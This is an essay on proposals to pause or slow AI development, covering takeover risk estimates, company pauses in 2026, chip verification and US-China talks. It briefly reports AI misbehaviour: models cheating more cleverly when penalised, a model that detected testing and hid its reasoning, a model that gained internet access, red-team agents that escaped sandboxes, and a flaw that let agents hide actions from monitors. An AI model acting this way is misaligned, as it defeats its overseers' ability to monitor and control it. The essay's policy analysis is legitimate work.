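The best argument for pausing later is that AI already speeds up some research, and better AI should speed it up more. If a future model tripled the pace of safety work, a one-year pause then would accomplish as much as a three-year pause now. Irving describes a last-minute pause, in which developers close to building a very dangerous model stop for a few months, move staff and computers to safety work, and accept safer algorithms that run two to ten times slower.

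*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that even if AI does most of the safety research, it still matters how long the AI has to do it. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of purely human research would probably fail, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might succeed within a few years. However, people would first need to solve part of the problem themselves to know which AI researchers to trust.

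Paul Christiano wants AI development to begin slowing down now. In his Toronto lectures of November 2026, he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He expects people to take some precautions, which would make the real risk lower but still exceptionally high.

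In a podcast interview that Zvi quotes, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of losing control in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. He thought the risk would be well above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. These are personal judgements, and he told his audience that no quantitative model or set of comparable events could provide a number.

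Part of Christiano's evidence is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. According to BetaKit, he also argued that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than the whole previous decade had. He expects the same to happen in AI research. He concedes that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more money. He also says that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

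None of this would rule out a pause next year. He wants to start now because people don't yet have a reliable way to stop. A laboratory that stopped late, with a very powerful model already on its computers, would have to keep the model from leaking, and he doesn't think any laboratory's security is good enough. He also doubts that present methods of assessing risk would reveal the right moment to stop. He therefore wants to slow development until security, governance and risk management are good enough to make a later stop possible.

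That argument holds even if his odds are much too high. METR took eleven weeks to estimate the pace of one cooperative company. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month explosion, a government that needed three months to measure the change and six more to agree on a response would act only after about half the time had passed. But an early slowdown could use up the public's patience before the most useful moment to pause, so the argument is strongest for measures that make a later stop easier.

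### From a speed limit to a halt

The proposals vary widely in how much they would slow AI development. Dario Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is among the milder. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Outside evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could provide evidence for a decision to slow down.

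Under the emergency rules that Chan and colleagues suggest, companies might have to install adequate monitoring or consult more widely before continuing. Governments might also limit how much AI abilities could increase in a given period. At 4.5 months per doubling, software quality grows about 6.3-fold in a year, so a cap at that level would change nothing today. If each doubling took two weeks, developers would reach the yearly cap in just over five weeks. The cap would be hard to enforce because nobody can yet measure abilities precisely enough to tell when a company has reached it.

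Rodriguez compares two simpler designs. Under a system of checkpoints, a company could keep improving a model until it showed a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The company would have to prove that it could control the model before going further. This causes little delay if the proof is easy, but it relies on tests that no longer work well. GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that testers were examining it, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. OpenAI released it even though the testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

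A speed limit would cap the computing power used in any training run and raise that cap slowly. It could apply before a dangerous model existed, but better algorithms would partly offset it. Each year, developers need only about a third as much computing power to get the same result, so the effective size of a run would still roughly triple annually under a fixed cap. Regulators would have to lower the cap by about two-thirds a year to keep the effective size constant. Research into algorithms also needs computing power for experiments, so a cap that covered experiments might slow those improvements.

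*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a much longer slowdown. The United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join them. Each country regulates its own companies. Companies publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can check the models' safety and rivals can catch up. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stays there until superintelligence arrives in 2040, or later if nobody has worked out how to make it safe by then.

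Life would still change quickly under Plan A. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Its creators put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

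Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they don't believe that a decade of careful progress towards superintelligence would make it safe to build. Their book proposes that an international authority monitor anybody who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, and that countries ban research into more efficient AI methods. Governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. The halt has no fixed end date. It would give people the most time of any of these proposals, but it would need the strictest enforcement for the longest period. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The reading list for The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026) gives its date as 23 September 2026.

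Irving thinks governments should attempt defensive work, temporary pauses and a broader treaty, and see how far they get. He argues that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly heads of AI companies and national leaders, could substantially slow frontier AI development. Negotiation is easier with so few people, but any one of them can block an agreement. If nine people each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, there would be only a 13% chance that all nine would agree. Their decisions aren't really independent, though. Most would accept only if the others did, so once a few had committed, the rest could follow. Irving notes that none of the company heads wants to hear the argument for going first.

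### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. Rodriguez writes that after OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that training aimed at deployment stopped for two weeks and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

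OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. It stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

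OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough, and disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published results from a separate pilot review of OpenAI's systems, which found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified this.

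The pauses show that a company can stop valuable training at short notice and use the time to find real faults. They were far too short to change the general pace of AI development. Eleven days is about 8% of a 4.5-month doubling time, and OpenAI's competitors didn't have to stop at the same time. The faults that led to the pauses were also specific, and engineers could repair them in weeks. A company that discovered bad aims in its best model might not know what to repair, so it would have no obvious date to restart.

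A company that pauses for longer risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A pause would put a company further behind during an intelligence explosion. If a competitor's research ran at ten times today's pace, a one-month pause would give the competitor time to make ten months of progress at today's pace. Rodriguez therefore wants rules that apply to every company at once.

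### Would rivals carry on?

Governments face the same problem with one another. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says attackers are already using dangerous Chinese models and argues that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China. If only the more careful country stops, the less careful one may build the first superintelligence.

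Bessent also said that China was probably many years behind in making chips. If so, the United States has room for some delay. But Edwards and Emberson estimate that the best freely downloadable models, many of which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, which suggests much less room. Kokotajlo thinks the two gaps are consistent, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones.

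How far that works depends on how much Chinese developers could discover for themselves, which nobody has tested. Copying a rival's discoveries is easier than making new ones, so a country that relies on copying would probably progress more slowly once it caught up, though it wouldn't stop. A unilateral slowdown of a few months looks fairly safe on these figures, but a halt of several years would need Chinese participation.

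Self-interest might lead both countries to negotiate a slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI would turn on its owner under current conditions, which a nuclear weapon almost never does. A government that believed this would see little to gain from winning the race, but one that thought its own AI would stay obedient would see a slowdown mainly as helping its rival. Agreement therefore depends partly on what both governments believe about the danger, which is one reason to share evidence before negotiating limits.

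Theft could also undo the benefit of a delay. A model with a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte, would take a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In Christiano's scenario, a laboratory pauses because its new model is dangerous, a foreign government steals the model, and the laboratory must then compete with a less careful but equally well-equipped rival. Zvi thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up by their own efforts, but he shares the concern about theft. He thinks it is impossible to protect a model from a determined state once it runs on several companies' cloud computers, and difficult even if it never leaves the laboratory.

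The possibility of theft counts against a late pause more than an early one, because an early pause would leave no finished model to steal. Someone could still steal the methods for building one, which a researcher may be able to remember. Limits on computing power would make stolen methods less useful, but they would be less effective against a stolen model, which could run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

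A slowdown creates a further problem if factories keep making chips. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, even during a five-year halt in development, and the halt then collapses. Developers would restart with 32 times as much computing power as they had before. If research sped up in proportion to computing power, work that would have taken 32 months before the halt would take one. If it sped up only with the square root of computing power, the same work would take less than six months. In either case, people would have five more years before the dangerous period but much less warning time within it.

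Plan A deals with this by requiring countries, if the agreement fails, to destroy the data centres they built after it was made. That would return everyone to roughly the computing power they started with. But a government that expected a new race would want to keep its data centres, and might suspect that the other side was keeping some too. The requirement therefore needs enforcement that works even when governments no longer trust each other. Limiting chip production would avoid the problem, but it would be worse for everyone who wanted more chips for ordinary uses.

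### Checking the chips

An agreement to slow down is worth little if either side can break it secretly. AI is easier to inspect than most software because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in data centres large enough to declare. It also estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

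Inspectors would first compare chip sales with the chips in declared data centres to see whether any were missing. They would then need to find out what the chips were doing without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks for this. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so a country that defeated one might still fail to defeat the rest.

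A monitoring device might measure how much data the chips exchange. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips to exchange data continually, while answering a customer's question needs a much smaller group. Equipment that limited traffic between small groups of chips could therefore allow a company to serve customers but not to train a large model. Newer kinds of training are harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task. An automated researcher also looks much like a model serving a customer. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research, and inspectors would have to tell the two apart to enforce this.

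Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. A country's experts would also look for ways to fool the devices, and an advanced AI could help them. Small amounts of hidden computing power might also matter. By Chan and colleagues' figures, a secret stock of chips 1% as large as OpenAI's could run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers.

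Kokotajlo answers that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible under Plan A, where the open projects keep advancing, although the secret project could read everything they published. Under a complete halt, the open projects would stop advancing, so even slow progress would eventually put a secret project ahead. A halt therefore needs much better detection than a slowdown, which helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want to monitor such small groups of chips and to stop research on efficiency.

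### The cost of waiting

A slowdown would also delay any benefits superintelligence might bring. Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to its dangers, makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive now will die unless medicine improves enormously. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

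A rough calculation shows how the case for delay depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths, on average, as adding 0.75 percentage points to the risk of killing everyone. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk by more than 0.75 points. For someone who accepts Christiano's coin flip, a year of good safety work could easily do that. Someone who thinks the total risk is only 1% would reject a two-year delay, because it would have to reduce the risk by more than 1.5 points.

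The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths immediately is very generous, since trials and treatment take time. A smaller benefit would make delay look better. Bostrom also concentrates on people already alive. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations will accept a far longer delay for a small reduction in extinction risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. And while a patient can refuse an operation, the people who build superintelligence would be taking the risk for everyone.

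Irving adds that much of the benefit wouldn't have to wait, because companies have barely learned to use existing models. He thinks the economy would go on gaining from them for ten years even if all new training stopped. He admits that stronger models would do more things and do them more cheaply, so a slowdown would still do harm, mainly to people who need something that present models can't provide, such as a cure for a disease that will kill them within a few years.

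Powers to slow AI could also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one. A leader might declare an emergency, take control of the data centres and never give it up. Clear thresholds, time limits, courts and published reasons for each decision would make such abuse harder, and Plan A's open research would make favouritism easier to spot. These safeguards take time, and officials would be tempted to drop them in a real emergency. Leaving AI alone carries the same danger, because an intelligence explosion could give one company or government a power that no court could check.

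### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

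Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he hadn't said whether the warning channel was working.

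Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a person's involvement, and that this would not affect their competition over AI. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, but reports that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the countries would negotiate them.

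None of these agreements slows AI development. The military rule limits what governments do with AI, and the warning channel would help after something had gone wrong. Shared testing methods come closest to preparing for a slowdown, because two countries would struggle to agree on checkpoints if they measured danger differently. Kokotajlo imagines something more like the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact even as the two sides spied on each other.

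On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. The restrictions may slow AI development in China and so make it easier for the United States to slow its own. They also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would be harder for inspectors to count than chips from a shared supply chain.
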